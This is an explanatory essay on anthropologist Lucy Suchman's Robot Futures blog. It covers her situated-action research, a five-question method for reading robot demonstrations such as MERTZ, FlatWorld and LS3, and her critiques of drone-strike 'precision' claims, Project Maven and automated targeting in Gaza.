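# Lucy Suchman's Robot Futures blog and its way of reading robot demonstrations

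## Lucy Suchman and the Robot Futures blog

Robot Futures is a blog by Lucy Suchman, an American anthropologist who has studied how people interact with machines since the late 1970s. She started it in 2012 to comment on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), especially their use in war. The public mostly sees robots in staged or filmed demonstrations, which their makers or sponsors arrange to show what the machines can do. Claims about AI reach the public in much the same way, through speeches and briefing papers. Suchman examines this material as an ethnographer, a researcher who closely observes what people do. She asks what had to be in place for the machine to perform and who put it there. She began working this way long before the blog, in a study of a photocopier.

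### From Berkeley to Xerox

Suchman went to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968. Suchman (2018) recalls in *Openings* that the anthropologist Laura Nader was then urging colleagues to "study up", turning from people at the margins to the elite institutions that held power over them. Suchman also took an interest in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that examines how people produce ordinary social order from one moment to the next. These two influences led her to plan a doctorate on the everyday workings of corporate power. While looking for a corporation that would let an anthropologist in, she came by luck to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California.

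Suchman's *Curriculum Vitae* lists 21 years there. She started as a research intern in 1979, and from 1989 to 2000 she was principal scientist and head of a group on work practice and technology. She and her colleagues studied an airport, a Silicon Valley law firm and a state department of transportation, and according to Lancaster University's *Professor Lucy Suchman*, they developed prototype information systems in those workplaces. So Suchman knows first-hand how people get a prototype to work in front of an audience. Computer scientists also took the criticism seriously. In 2002 she received the Benjamin Franklin Medal in Computer and Cognitive Science. The recipients just before and after her were Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, both founders of AI.

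### The photocopier study and situated action

The research began with a complaint that a Xerox copier was "too complicated". In *#36 If Machines Talked*, Podknife's notes to a podcast interview, Suchman recalls how much the complaint intrigued her. One tape from this work, which became famous, shows two men trying and failing to make double-sided copies. Xerox executives scoffed at the men's technological illiteracy, until Suchman pointed out that both were computer scientists and that one was Allen Newell, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The story comes second-hand, from a 2018 *New Statesman* article by Ian Leslie that Edson (2019) quotes. If it is right, a lack of technical knowledge cannot fully explain why the men struggled. In the 1950s Newell and Herbert Simon had written some of the first AI programs, and their work helped to establish the view of intelligent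 action that Suchman came to dispute, in which an agent forms a plan and then carries it out.

Her dissertation, which became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), centres on a computerised help system for a large copier. The user first answered on-screen questions about the job, such as whether the original was a bound book and whether the copies should be double-sided. The system used the answers to select a plan, a set sequence of steps, and displayed the instructions for each step in turn. It moved to the next step when it detected a change in the machine, such as a button press.

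Suchman filmed first-time users in pairs, because people working together talk about what they are doing. She then set out the recordings in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what it displayed in response, and the designers' reason for that response. The columns show how little of the scene reached the system. If two users argued at length over what an instruction meant without touching the machine, the system registered nothing.

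Suchman identified two kinds of trouble. In a "false alarm", users conclude from the display that they have made a mistake when they have not. In a "garden path", they have made a mistake, but their action happens to match a step the system can accept, so the display moves on and nobody notices for a while.

From this material Suchman argued that people act by responding to circumstances as they arise, and that a plan is one resource among others. She calls this view situated action. Her example is a canoeist who looks down at a stretch of rapids and decides to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the rapids, the canoeist steers by practised skill and the feel of the current, in ways the plan did not specify. The plan was useful because it put the canoe in a good position to start.

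The copier study also gives a reason for caution about any machine that performs smoothly. When a pair of users finished a job without trouble, the machine had only matched a few signals to a stored sequence, while the users worked out what the instructions referred to, tried things and corrected each other. An onlooker might well have concluded that the machine had followed what they were doing. On a garden path, the exchange looked smooth because an error had gone unnoticed. A smooth run is therefore only weak evidence that a machine understands the situation, since a machine that understands nothing can also produce one if the people around it compensate. The evidence is stronger if the machine copes with conditions that its makers did not arrange and the observer can see what everyone nearby is doing.

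The study was small and concerned a single system, and its theory had able critics. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in the journal *Cognitive Science* that traditional programs, which manipulate symbols, can adjust to changes around them as they run, so situated action requires no break with that approach. Suchman replied in the same volume. Vera and Simon may well have been right about what such programs can do in principle, but their objection doesn't affect the point about evidence, which concerns what a spectator can reasonably infer from one good run of any kind of program.

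### Figuration, demystification and closed worlds

Suchman's second book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), reprints the first with annotations and adds five chapters in which humanlike machines are a main concern. Much of the vocabulary she later used to discuss robots and weapons comes from this period.

*Figuration* is the way images, words and designs give humans and machines a character, such as helper, pet or enemy. Large eyes and a child's voice encourage people to treat a robot as a child before it has done anything. In a 2013 talk, Suchman described her constant interest as the relation between material practices and "cultural imaginaries", the shared resources people have for thinking about the world. As an example, she cited her reading of a short video of MERTZ, a sociable robot.

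*Demystification* means describing a system by what it computes, who works on it and who answers for it, instead of by its supposed intelligence. Suchman has used the word across two decades of work, including in a chapter title of the 2007 book and in the title of a 2016 lecture, "Demystification of AI as an Ethical Project". On the blog, Suchman (2018), in *Unpriming the pump*, offers "a more demystifying description" of AI as technology that automates parts of human activity that people conventionally think require intelligence. This description refers to a human convention about which tasks require intelligence, and leaves open whether the machine has any.

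A *closed world* is a setting limited enough for someone to specify its goals and conditions in advance, such as a board game. Nobody can do that for an *open world*, such as a street or a battlefield. In *What is AI*, a 2023 conversation with the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, Suchman argues that robots have succeeded to the extent that engineers have in effect closed the world around them. Her examples are the automated assembly line, which engineers build to suit the robot, and the Amazon warehouse, where people still "fill the gaps" between the machines. As with the copier, but on a larger scale, the whole arrangement produces the performance, and a description that credits the robot alone leaves out the engineering and the staff.

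### The turn to war

In 2000 Suchman moved to Lancaster University in England, where she is now professor emerita. She writes that her years at Xerox were fruitful but also raised questions about how design work systematically excludes politics from what designers consider. After leaving the company, she could return to the political concerns of her student years, particularly US militarism, in which she felt implicated as a citizen.

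This posed a practical problem for Suchman, an anthropologist who believes in studying practices where they happen but had spent her life avoiding military settings. *Anthropological investigations of MIME-NET* (2012), her post for CASTAC's blog on the anthropology of technology, describes a visit to a laboratory, the Mixed Reality Lab of the Institute for Creative Technologies in California. There she met a former member of Flatworld, a project in which people from Hollywood film and gaming helped to build transportable simulations of places where US forces were operating. The former member gave her access to an archive of project materials, but actual fieldwork remained, in her word, an "aspiration". Her knowledge of military technology comes largely from documents, laboratories and public events, whereas at Xerox she had watched the users herself.

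The link with her earlier research was "situational awareness", the military term for keeping a clear and current picture of what is going on around one. In April 2016 Suchman testified on the subject in Geneva, at a meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The laws of war require soldiers to attack only legitimate targets. Suchman argues that such rules "presuppose, rather than specify" the comprehension and judgment needed to apply them in an actual situation. Like the canoeist's plan, the rule is a resource for a person who can already read the scene, and a programmer cannot supply that ability just by encoding the rule. Her essay also claims that AI lacks such capacities "now and for the foreseeable future". That prediction does not follow from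 the argument about rules, since one can accept that a rule does not contain judgment and still think that a machine might acquire it in some other way.

Suchman also campaigns for limits on robotic weapons as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (Suchman, 2015), she explains why she signed a call by AI and robotics researchers for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, she also helped write a letter, released with more than 90 academic signatories, that urged Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for automating the analysis of drone video. Because she is a participant in the dispute, readers should check her blog posts as they would any participant's account.

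### The blog as a publication

In 2012, Suchman described Robot Futures as a new year's resolution to write something "more timely and critical than journal publications allow" about robotics and AI, particularly remotely controlled warfare. She was troubled by the use of armed drones and the arming of ground robots such as the 710 Warrior, made by iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. She admitted that academic deadlines had already limited her posts. Her Lancaster profile calls the blog "occasional", and neither account gives a number of posts.

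ICRAC republished two entries on its website, and they are the only contributions listed on its page *Lucy Suchman*. The earlier one, "The vagaries of 'precision' in targeted killing", questions US claims about drone strikes. ICRAC posted it on 29 June 2012, but Suchman must have written it about eight weeks earlier, since she places a White House adviser's speech of 30 April in "the past week". The later one, on a UN briefing paper about AI, appeared on Robot Futures on 7 April 2018 and on ICRAC's site the next day. This was just before the CCW meeting that the paper was meant to inform, so the entry was as timely as Suchman had hoped the blog would be.

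The day and title of the blog's first post are not established. The latest confirmed post is dated 7 April 2018, but later ones may exist. Suchman continued to comment publicly elsewhere. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) features her on the automation of warfare, and *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes her chapter on human control of weapons.

The two reposted entries show the kind of material Suchman discusses on the blog. One sets an official's speech beside testimony from an activists' conference, and the other sets a UN primer beside a US position paper. Neither analyses a robot demonstration. Her detailed reading of a demonstration, the MERTZ video, appeared in a 2011 academic article. The blog therefore shows how she reads official claims, but her method for reading demonstrations has to be drawn from that article and her talks.

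Suchman's blog posts and her academic writing share ideas. *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, a 2020 journal article, returns to the claims of precision she discussed in the 2012 post. Two pieces from 2018 match more closely. In the April post, Suchman observes that the UN paper's example of machine learning, winning at chess, leaves out a requirement that somebody be able to state the goal in a form a computer can process. Her essay that July applies the same requirement to weapons. To hand over the decision to kill, designers would have to specify in computable terms what makes a person a legitimate target, which under the law means an opponent who is engaged in combat and poses an imminent threat. The rules of chess define winning, but Suchman writes that there is ample evidence that even telling combatants from non-combatants has become more uncertain under present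 conditions of war. The post makes its point in one sentence, while the essay adds the legal standard and the reasoning about judgment behind it.

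## How to read a robot demonstration

A successful demonstration shows that a machine did something at least once, in a setting that somebody prepared. How much more a viewer can conclude depends on the preparation, which Suchman examines in her writings on robots and simulations. The five questions below, and their order, are reconstructed from several of her works, since she gives no checklist.

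1. Who made the showing, and who paid for it? Suchman, in *Configuring the Other*, a 2016 article on a military simulation, starts with the money: the US Army allocated $45 million over five years for the institute that built the system. She also considers whom its designer was addressing in a filmed tour, and imagines people who might be impressed by the system and persuaded of its potential.

2. What does the frame leave out? Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, the transcript of her 2013 talk, discusses a video still of a civil engineer at work that shows little more than a hand and a screen. The engineer had tramped around under the planned bridge and sat through community meetings, and she used what she had learned there to read the drawing. Andreas Lloyd, who took notes at a 2009 talk, records what Suchman asks next: how could the frame be wider,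 and how can people take responsibility for where they cut? With a robot video, the missing parts may include operators, failed takes and prepared ground.

3. What work do the people present do to make the machine succeed? Suchman, in *Agencies in Technology Design*, takes up a warning from Donna Haraway, a historian of science, that when this labour is hidden "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified". One example is keyhole surgery, where staff, most of them women, keep adjusting the arrangement of cameras, monitors and people. Hardly anyone calls them designers.

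4. What story is the robot cast in? The same essay follows the scholar Alexandra Chasin, who argues that a machine presented as an obliging servant hides the labour of the people who make its chips, write its software and keep it running.

5. What would have to hold outside the demonstration? In the simulation article, Suchman takes the ideas behind virtual reality seriously but remains sceptical about how far the technology delivers on them. A viewer who shares her scepticism has to work out which conditions the makers supplied and whether anyone would supply them elsewhere.

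Scientific papers do not always supply what a demonstration leaves out. Alač and colleagues, who studied a social robotics laboratory, observe that roboticists run rich experiments on how people and robots interact but do not report their own part in those interactions. Suchman makes a related complaint in a handbook chapter, excerpted by a reader in *Suchman Feminist STS and the Sciences of the Artificial* (2013). She writes that AI researchers had come to speak routinely of situated action, but most had not considered what it implied about their own relations to the machines they studied.

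### MERTZ in the lobby

Researchers built the robot MERTZ to draw people into interaction, and they put it in the lobby of MIT's Stata Center, which houses computer science and AI, for a week. A group of visitors filmed their encounter with it on a phone and posted the video on YouTube. Suchman says she loves the video because it is much more impromptu than most demos.

The answers to the first two questions are therefore unusual. The visitors made the video, although the researchers chose the robot and the place. The lobby was a better test than a laboratory because the researchers could not script what passers-by did. It was still a sheltered spot in a building full of people used to computers. The clip also leaves out the rest of the week.

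Suchman concentrates on the work the visitors did. The researchers wanted to know how accurately MERTZ recognised faces and mapped the words people said to it. She followed the encounter from moment to moment and saw people doing everything they could to be successful conversation partners. They turned themselves into "appropriately cartoonish subjects" to engage the robot in the way it required. At other moments they laughed and asked one another questions, and MERTZ became an object that puzzled and pleased them. The robot converted fragments of sound and motion into signals and used its built-in logic to produce replies. Suchman notes that none of this byplay appears in the researchers' graphs or papers.

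A robot's success rate measures the robot and its user together, as with the copier. If a visitor leans in, holds still and speaks slowly until the robot responds, the researchers could fairly record a success, but the visitor's adjustments contributed to it. To separate the two contributions, the researchers would need to compare visitors who adapt with visitors who behave as they would towards another person.

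One clip cannot show how typical the encounter was, and people may be more likely to post encounters they enjoy. People's adaptation to a robot is also not necessarily a defect. Adults simplify their speech for small children, who learn from it, and some roboticists hoped robots would learn this way too. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory describes such hopes on its page about Kismet, an earlier sociable robot. The project evaluated people's willingness to provide "scaffolding", or support that would help the robot learn. Kismet's designers openly counted this human work as part of the design. Suchman's question still matters when someone else presents the result as the robot's own ability.

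### Kismet and its designer

Suchman (2011) examines staged encounters with the robots MERTZ, Kismet and Robota. She contrasts these robots with laboratory animals, which biologists increasingly standardise so that others can replicate their experiments. Roboticists tend to present a humanoid as an individual, which makes an encounter with it harder to treat as a repeatable experiment.

A reader can answer several of the questions about Kismet from MIT's own publicity. According to MIT News' *team builds sociable robot* (2001), the sponsors were the Office of Naval Research, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Japanese telephone company NTT. About 15 computers behind a wall did the processing, and the team had asked cartoon animators how to make a lifeless thing appear alive. In the laboratory's overview video, Kismet's designer, Cynthia Breazeal, interacts with the robot. She presumably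 knew better than anyone which tones and movements it could respond to, so the video is weak evidence of how it would respond to a stranger. The laboratory's tests with "naive subjects", people who did not know the system, are better evidence.

In *Reconfiguring human-robot relations*, Suchman (2006) told a robotics conference that she aimed at "demystifying and reenchanting" encounters with robots. Her pleasure in the MERTZ video fits that aim, since it comes from the interplay between the visitors and the machine.

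### The FlatWorld tour

FlatWorld, the military simulation whose archive Suchman obtained, ran at the Institute for Creative Technologies from 2001 to 2007. Large screens formed the walls of a room with a real door and props, so a trainee could open the door onto a virtual street. Paramount Studios built the physical set for the first version. In the archive of more than 1,000 files, Suchman found a video of a tour that the lead designer, Jarrell Pair, gave in 2005.

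Pair says in the video that this is not "a story-based demo". He means to show what the system can do technically and lets viewers imagine its uses. But the soundtrack combines Islamic calls to prayer with gunfire even before he opens the door. He then uses a tablet to trigger one effect after another. A drone flies past the doorway and reappears on another screen, showing that a single continuous world surrounds the room. A helicopter lands loudly to demonstrate how an instructor can raise stress.

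Then there is a knock at the door, and Pair opens it to a masked gunman, who yells in Arabic and fires. The gunman is there to show that virtual people appear life-size and in three dimensions. Pair stands impassively, makes him disappear and brings on an American soldier, whom he calls "our hero". Later a boy on a balcony shouts to the Americans and throws rocks, and each rock makes a sound as it hits the floor.

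Every effect has a technical purpose, but the demonstration could have shown life-size figures just as well with a postman at the door. Suchman's reading depends on choices such as who appears there. She finds that the tour divides real people from virtual ones, Americans from others, and friends from enemies. These divisions overlap but don't match exactly, since the rescuing soldier is virtual too. She admits that the video disconcerted her, and she wonders how Pair could work among these figures and treat them as features of a system.

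The gunman is there because the Army was paying for a combat trainer, and a combat trainer needs gunmen. The tour was therefore never purely technical, because it also showed the sponsor's idea of its enemy. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, Suchman suggests that repeated training helps to produce the enemy that soldiers believe they are learning to recognise. Although the tour illustrates what trainees would see, finding out what they would learn would require comparing the decisions of soldiers who had trained in the simulation with those of soldiers who had not.

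Later history gives some evidence of how the technology performed outside the tour. In 2007 the project culminated in the Infantry Immersion Trainer, a mock Iraqi village in an abandoned tomato factory at Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California. Its design team reported that the virtual characters could interact so little that an operator behind the scenes had to control them continuously. The flat images also caused trouble, because Marines learn to assess a threat by moving around a person. A Marine who moved around a virtual bomber "behind" a real couch saw only the couch meeting the wall. Pair had done the operator's job in full view, using a tablet, but a viewer of his tour might not have guessed that the trainer would need someone to do it all the time.

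The US broadcaster PBS filmed the new trainer for a documentary, *Full Immersion*, and Suchman pays close attention to the editing. In the opening scene, Marines burst into a room and fire. The camera then turns to a bullet-ridden wall with a projected image of a woman in a headscarf. What appears to be the same scene returns later, but now two gunmen stand beside her and fall as the bullets hit. A viewer of the first version would not know whom the Marines were shooting at. The documentary also includes the Marines' upcoming deployment to Afghanistan but leaves out that they have been training in an imitation of Iraq.

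Some evidence favours the trainer. When a Marine in the film shoots a virtual civilian, the operator calls it a mistake and says that instructors will go over it afterwards. In the design team's assessment, the system scored highest for teaching when and how far Marines may use force. Suchman contrasts this with a 2008 raid on the Afghan village of Azizabad, where US commanders first reported five dead women and children, while the UN and the Afghan government counted 90 dead civilians. The raid shows how badly identification can go wrong in war, but it is not evidence about the trainer's effectiveness, because Suchman does not show that the troops involved had used it.

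### LS3, the robot pack mule

Boston Dynamics researchers animated the bodies of the virtual people in an early project at the same institute. The company, founded in 1992 as an MIT spin-off, is much better known for its videos of walking robots. BINJ's *The Fantasy Robots of Boston Dynamics* points out that most of the machines resemble animals and that staff kick and pull at them on camera.

One of these was BigDog, a four-legged load carrier. Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down* reports the company's figures of four miles an hour, a 340-pound load and 35-degree slopes. A kick is a reasonable test because the robot has to recover from a push it has not planned for. But the staff decide how hard to kick and which take to publish, so a video of the robot staying upright doesn't justify the headline's "cannot". The name and gait also invite viewers to see an animal.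 In *latest robot videos from Boston Dynamics*, a message to colleagues, the computer scientist Touretzky (2019) found the company's smaller robot Spot "kind of cute" and recommended a video of its humanoid Atlas as fuel for nightmares. Such reactions reflect how the robots are presented and give little evidence of what either machine can do.

BigDog's larger successor was the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, which people often called a robot mule. The following reading applies the five questions to LS3, but it is not Suchman's own.

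DARPA and the Marine Corps funded LS3 to get a machine that would follow a squad for 20 miles, carrying 400 pounds of equipment, without refuelling. Those figures began as the sponsors' targets, though reports sometimes gave them as the robot's abilities. In September 2012, at a base in Virginia, DARPA showed the robot to General James Amos, commandant of the Marine Corps, the service that might use it. A short outdoor showing can establish that a robot walks, keeps its balance and follows a person, but not that it can cover 20 miles, which would take five hours at BigDog's four miles an hour.

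Calling the robot a mule also draws attention to the load it carries. A real mule grazes, recovers from minor injuries and is quiet most of the time. LS3 had a loud petrol engine that needed fuel and mechanics. For the robot to be useful outside a demonstration, a patrol would have to be able to repair it, get it across any terrain on the route and tolerate the noise.

Marines tried the robot in the field, including at a large exercise in Hawaii in 2014, where it carried supplies. In December 2015 a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told Military.com that the service had shelved it. The main reason was its noise, which would give away a unit's position. Repairs and the difficulty of fitting the machine into a patrol also counted against it.

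This is easier to see in hindsight. Anyone at the 2012 showing could hear the noise, and DARPA was already presenting quieter running as a sign of progress. The questions would have helped a viewer in 2012 list noise, fuel, repairs and terrain as possible obstacles, but it took trials with Marines to show which would be decisive.

### When demonstrated robots become products

Spot, also from Boston Dynamics, became famous through the same kind of video as LS3, but it is smaller and runs on electric motors, without LS3's engine noise. By September 2019, as Touretzky told his colleagues, the company was leasing it to potential industry partners. Spot became the company's first commercial robot, although BINJ had included it among its "fantasy robots". It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from LS3 that the company's videos never led to products.

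Makers can also disclose how often takes fail. In a note on a 2019 video of Atlas performing a gymnastic routine, Boston Dynamics gave a success rate of about 80%. That rate is impressive for a somersaulting robot, but in a factory that repeated a task 1,000 times a day, it would mean about 200 failures a day, each of which somebody might have to fix.

This is one reason a demonstration is a poor guide to when a robot will be deployed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration. Deployment has a separate time scale, and he thinks people often make wildly wrong predictions because they jump from demonstration to deployment. By this account, a good demonstration is real progress, but the viewer still has to find out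 how much of the remaining work the makers have done.

Humanoids have made some progress from demonstrations to paid work. In 2024 Agility Robotics' Digit began paid work moving containers in a warehouse in Georgia. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics presented a production version of Atlas, which Hyundai, the company's owner, planned to put to work in a car plant from 2028. The warehouse and the car plant are both closed worlds, so success there would be little evidence that humanoids could work in homes or on streets. We also can't tell from a first contract and an announced plan how much paid work humanoids are doing in late 2026. A better measure would be the number of robots working under contract, the hours they work and how often a person has to step in.

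## How to check claims that military robots are precise

People can watch a robot mule walk, but they rarely see a whole drone strike. They depend on accounts from officials, who usually call armed drones "precise". Suchman (2012), in *The vagaries of 'precision' in targeted killing*, examines that word in light of two events in Washington that spring. On 28 and 29 April, activists and human rights lawyers held a Drone Summit about the people US strikes had killed in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. On 30 April, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, defended the strikes at the Wilson Center, a research institute.

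### Who counts as a militant

Suchman thinks Americans supported the strikes on the understanding that they killed only "militants". Much of her post is about how people come to be counted as militants.

Clive Stafford Smith of Reprieve, a British legal charity, told the summit that the US chose its targets using the same intelligence that had put people in Guantánamo Bay, where it had since cleared 80% of the detainees. It also routinely offered informants $5,000, a huge sum in the region. Shahzad Akbar, a Pakistani lawyer, said that strikes on houses came mostly at mealtimes and at night, when families were together. Tariq Aziz, a 16-year-old, had joined a project to document strikes with mobile phones. A drone strike on the car he was in killed him within 72 hours of his training. It remained unknown whether he was the intended target.

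Suchman then discusses "signature" strikes, in which attackers look from the air for behaviour that fits a profile of militancy and need not know a person's name. Carrying a gun might fit the profile, but she points out that being armed does not in itself make someone an imminent threat to the United States. The government had not released its criteria or evidence for putting people on its lists.

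The summit speakers opposed the strikes, and Suchman repeats their figures without checking them. The Guantánamo figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since officials can clear a detainee for release without deciding that they were wrong to suspect him. Her point about the secret criteria still holds, because an outsider who doesn't know what makes someone a "militant" can't tell whether a strike hit militants.

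### Hitting a target and choosing one

Suchman states her argument most plainly in a later essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books. She accuses defenders of automated targeting of confusing whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. She argues that doubts about legitimacy remain however accurate the weapon becomes.

Suppose analysts watch a man drive a white pickup to three farmhouses and unload long metal tubes at each one. They take the tubes for rocket parts and designate the truck as a target, but the tubes are pipes for wells. The missile works perfectly, landing within a metre of its aiming point and killing only the driver, an innocent man who might have survived a less accurate missile.

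Hitting a target is also much easier to test than identifying one. Suchman takes this idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examined how engineers came to regard nuclear missiles as accurate. MacKenzie found plenty of uncertainty in the tests, but the engineers could at least fire a missile and measure how far from the target it landed. They couldn't use a test range to check the judgment that the man in the pickup was a fighter. Somebody has to find out afterwards who he was, and Waziristan, the Pakistani region where the strikes were concentrated, was closed to outside journalists.

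Something close to the pickup example happened in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, when US forces attacked a convoy and reportedly killed 23 civilians. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, summarises the US military's own investigation in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (2013). The investigation found that the crew of a Predator drone had passed on misleading information about the convoy and was predisposed to see an attack go ahead. The case is better evidence for Suchman's argument than the summit testimony, because the finding comes from the side that carried out the attack.

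### What Brennan claimed

Brennan's boldest sentence appears in both Suchman's 2013 talk and her 2020 article. A footnote to the published talk wrongly places the speech at the Council on Foreign Relations on 3 April 2012. The prepared text, *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012), confirms that he gave it at the Wilson Center on 30 April, and the blog post also names the Wilson Center.

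In the Wilson Center's transcript, *The Efficacy and Ethics of U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, Brennan begins with the drone's ability to "precisely target a military objective" while limiting other damage. From this he concludes that one could argue no earlier weapon "allows us to distinguish more effectively" between an al-Qaida terrorist and innocent civilians. Suchman objects to this step from hitting a target precisely to telling people apart.

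Elsewhere in the speech, though, Brennan treats identification as a separate matter. A target must pass a legal review, and officials must have a "high degree of confidence" that the person being targeted is the terrorist they are after. He would not discuss how they reach that confidence because doing so would reveal intelligence methods. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public unable to check whether officials meet the standard. A few minutes earlier, Brennan had approvingly quoted the law professor Jack Goldsmith's advice that the government should disclose more about how it picks targets.

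The standard also covered fewer strikes than a listener might have assumed, because Brennan was describing strikes on specific members of al-Qaida. When someone in the audience asked about signature strikes, which target people whose names are unknown, he replied that he had not been speaking of those, but that all US attacks followed the rule of law. Being confident of a named person's identity is no safeguard in such strikes. Suchman takes this exchange from the *Los Angeles Times*, which also reported that the White House had approved signature strikes in Yemen that same month.

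Some accounts of armed robots leave out the people the robots target. In her 2013 talk, Suchman describes a November 2010 picture in the *New York Times*, with a caption about robots that soldiers operate from video-game-style consoles, "helping to keep humans away from danger". She asks which humans are meant. The robots endanger the people they are there to shoot, who are human too, so the caption would be accurate if it said "US soldiers" instead of "humans". Brennan was more careful than the caption writer. He said that drones reduce the danger to US personnel and, separately, that they reduce it for civilians, a claim that needs its own evidence.

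### What the casualty figures can show

Brennan called civilian deaths from the strikes "exceedingly rare". Suchman counters with Emmerson's 2013 figures of at least 400 civilians and another 200 probable noncombatants killed in Pakistan since 2004.

She presents these figures as Emmerson's own estimate, but Emmerson attributes them to the Pakistani government. Its records showed at least 330 strikes and 2,200 deaths, which would make confirmed civilians about 18% of the dead, or 27% with the probable noncombatants. Officials told him the figures were probably too low, because investigators had trouble reaching the area and families bury their dead quickly. Pakistan's government was not a neutral source, since it publicly objected to the strikes. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism kept its own count, and the low end of its estimate was 411 civilians, according to an article in the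 Airwars archive. Neither figure is compatible with "exceedingly rare" unless the US was using a much narrower definition of a civilian.

In their 2018 letter to Google, Suchman and her co-signatories mention the "blanket categorization of adult males as militants" in analyses of strikes. If analysts assume that every dead man was a militant, their count of civilian deaths will be low by definition. Emmerson warns that people who disagree about what counts as taking part in hostilities will almost inevitably arrive at different civilian tolls. So the first thing to ask about any civilian death toll is how its compilers classified dead men they could not identify.

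Suchman's 2020 article uses a longer run of the Bureau's data, covering 3,341 deaths in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau identified 190 of the dead as children, 534 as civilians and 52 as high-profile targets. That leaves 2,565 people, more than three-quarters of the total, under "other", which shows how little the public knows about most of the dead. In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* essay, Suchman calls the 52 "the actual targets of the attacks". This goes further than the data allow, because the "other" group could include many ordinary fighters whom the US meant to kill, as well as civilians whom nobody identified.

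All these counts also combine civilians whom the attackers mistook for fighters with civilians who were killed because they were near real ones. Only the mistaken identities directly support Suchman's distinction. The totals also don't show change over time. Emmerson notes that the main monitoring groups all recorded a marked fall in civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2012, both in number and as a share of all deaths.

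### Project Maven and the letter to Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were producing more video than its analysts could watch. Suchman pieces together from press reports how the system worked. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 object categories, and engineers trained software on them. The software then drew boxes around objects in new footage and attached their map coordinates, so that analysts knew where to look. When the team tried the software in a new area, differences in the surroundings caused problems, and the engineers had to revise it.

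Accuracy measures how often such software agrees with the people who labelled the images. If they marked certain trucks as "ISIS pickup trucks", a perfect score means the software picks out the same sort of truck they would have. The score does not show whether they were right about who drives such trucks, and Suchman asks what the profile of an ISIS pickup truck could even be.

Rarity makes this harder. Suchman quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google's parent company, who said in 2017 that AI is difficult to apply to terrorism because terrorism is so rare that there is little data to learn from. Rarity would cause trouble even for a well-trained system. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 trucks carry fighters, and software sorts 99% of each kind correctly. It will flag 99 of the fighters' trucks and 999 of the others, so about ten of every eleven flagged trucks will be harmless.

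In spring 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees protested against the company's engineering help for Maven. Suchman wrote an open letter in their support with Lilly Irani, who studies technology and labour, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology. In the letter, which ICRAC published as *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, they argue that the problems of targeted killing "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". They also ask Google to leave Maven, commit to not developing military technology, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June, the letter had 1,179 signatures, including that of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

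Google said Maven was "intended to save lives" and spare people tedious work. CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* (2018) quotes this defence with some scorn for the company's later retreat. The defence had some force, because Maven only labelled objects and people still decided what to do about them. The signatories replied that they expected commanders to reduce human review as they came to trust the software, and they pointed to plans to install it on the drones themselves.

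### What became of Google's pledge

On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Suchman and Asaro told the World Socialist Web Site (2018) that they were "gratified", and called for a clear and consistent stand against weaponising the technology. A week later, chief executive Sundar Pichai published Google's *AI Principles* (Fortune 2018), in which the company pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause injury. This was less than the letter had asked for. A company could argue that the principal purpose of video-labelling software is analysis, even if the Air Force uses the labels to choose targets.

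Suchman responded to Google's AI principles in a Robot Futures post called "Corporate Accountability", which her 2020 article cites as a critical reading of them. The article's reference list has the date 24 November 2018 for the post, but the post's web address contains 10 June, three days after Google published the principles. The blog therefore continued after the April 2018 post on the UN primer.

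Other companies, including the weapons start-up Anduril and the data firm Palantir, took over the work on Maven. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "stark" and noted that Google's executives had justified it by citing global competition for leadership in AI. The campaign got Google out of one contract, but the Pentagon kept the programme and Google's pledge lasted less than seven years.

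### Automated targeting in Gaza and Ukraine

Suchman returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay on Habsora ("the Gospel"), an Israeli system that uses AI to generate targets in Gaza. A Brazilian site that reposted the essay in Portuguese credits Robot Futures as the original publisher, so the blog was apparently still active that year.

Suchman argues that the promise of precision had become a pretext for killing faster. As evidence she cites more than 25,000 civilian casualties, including over 10,000 children, and the destruction of about 70% of Gaza's buildings and critical infrastructure. The first number should be described as total deaths, because it matches the Gaza health ministry's count at the time, which did not separate civilians from fighters. The toll also can't show how much the software contributed, since commanders decide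 how many bystanders' deaths they will accept for each target. Her argument about speed is stronger, because if a system halves the deaths per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, 50% more people die.

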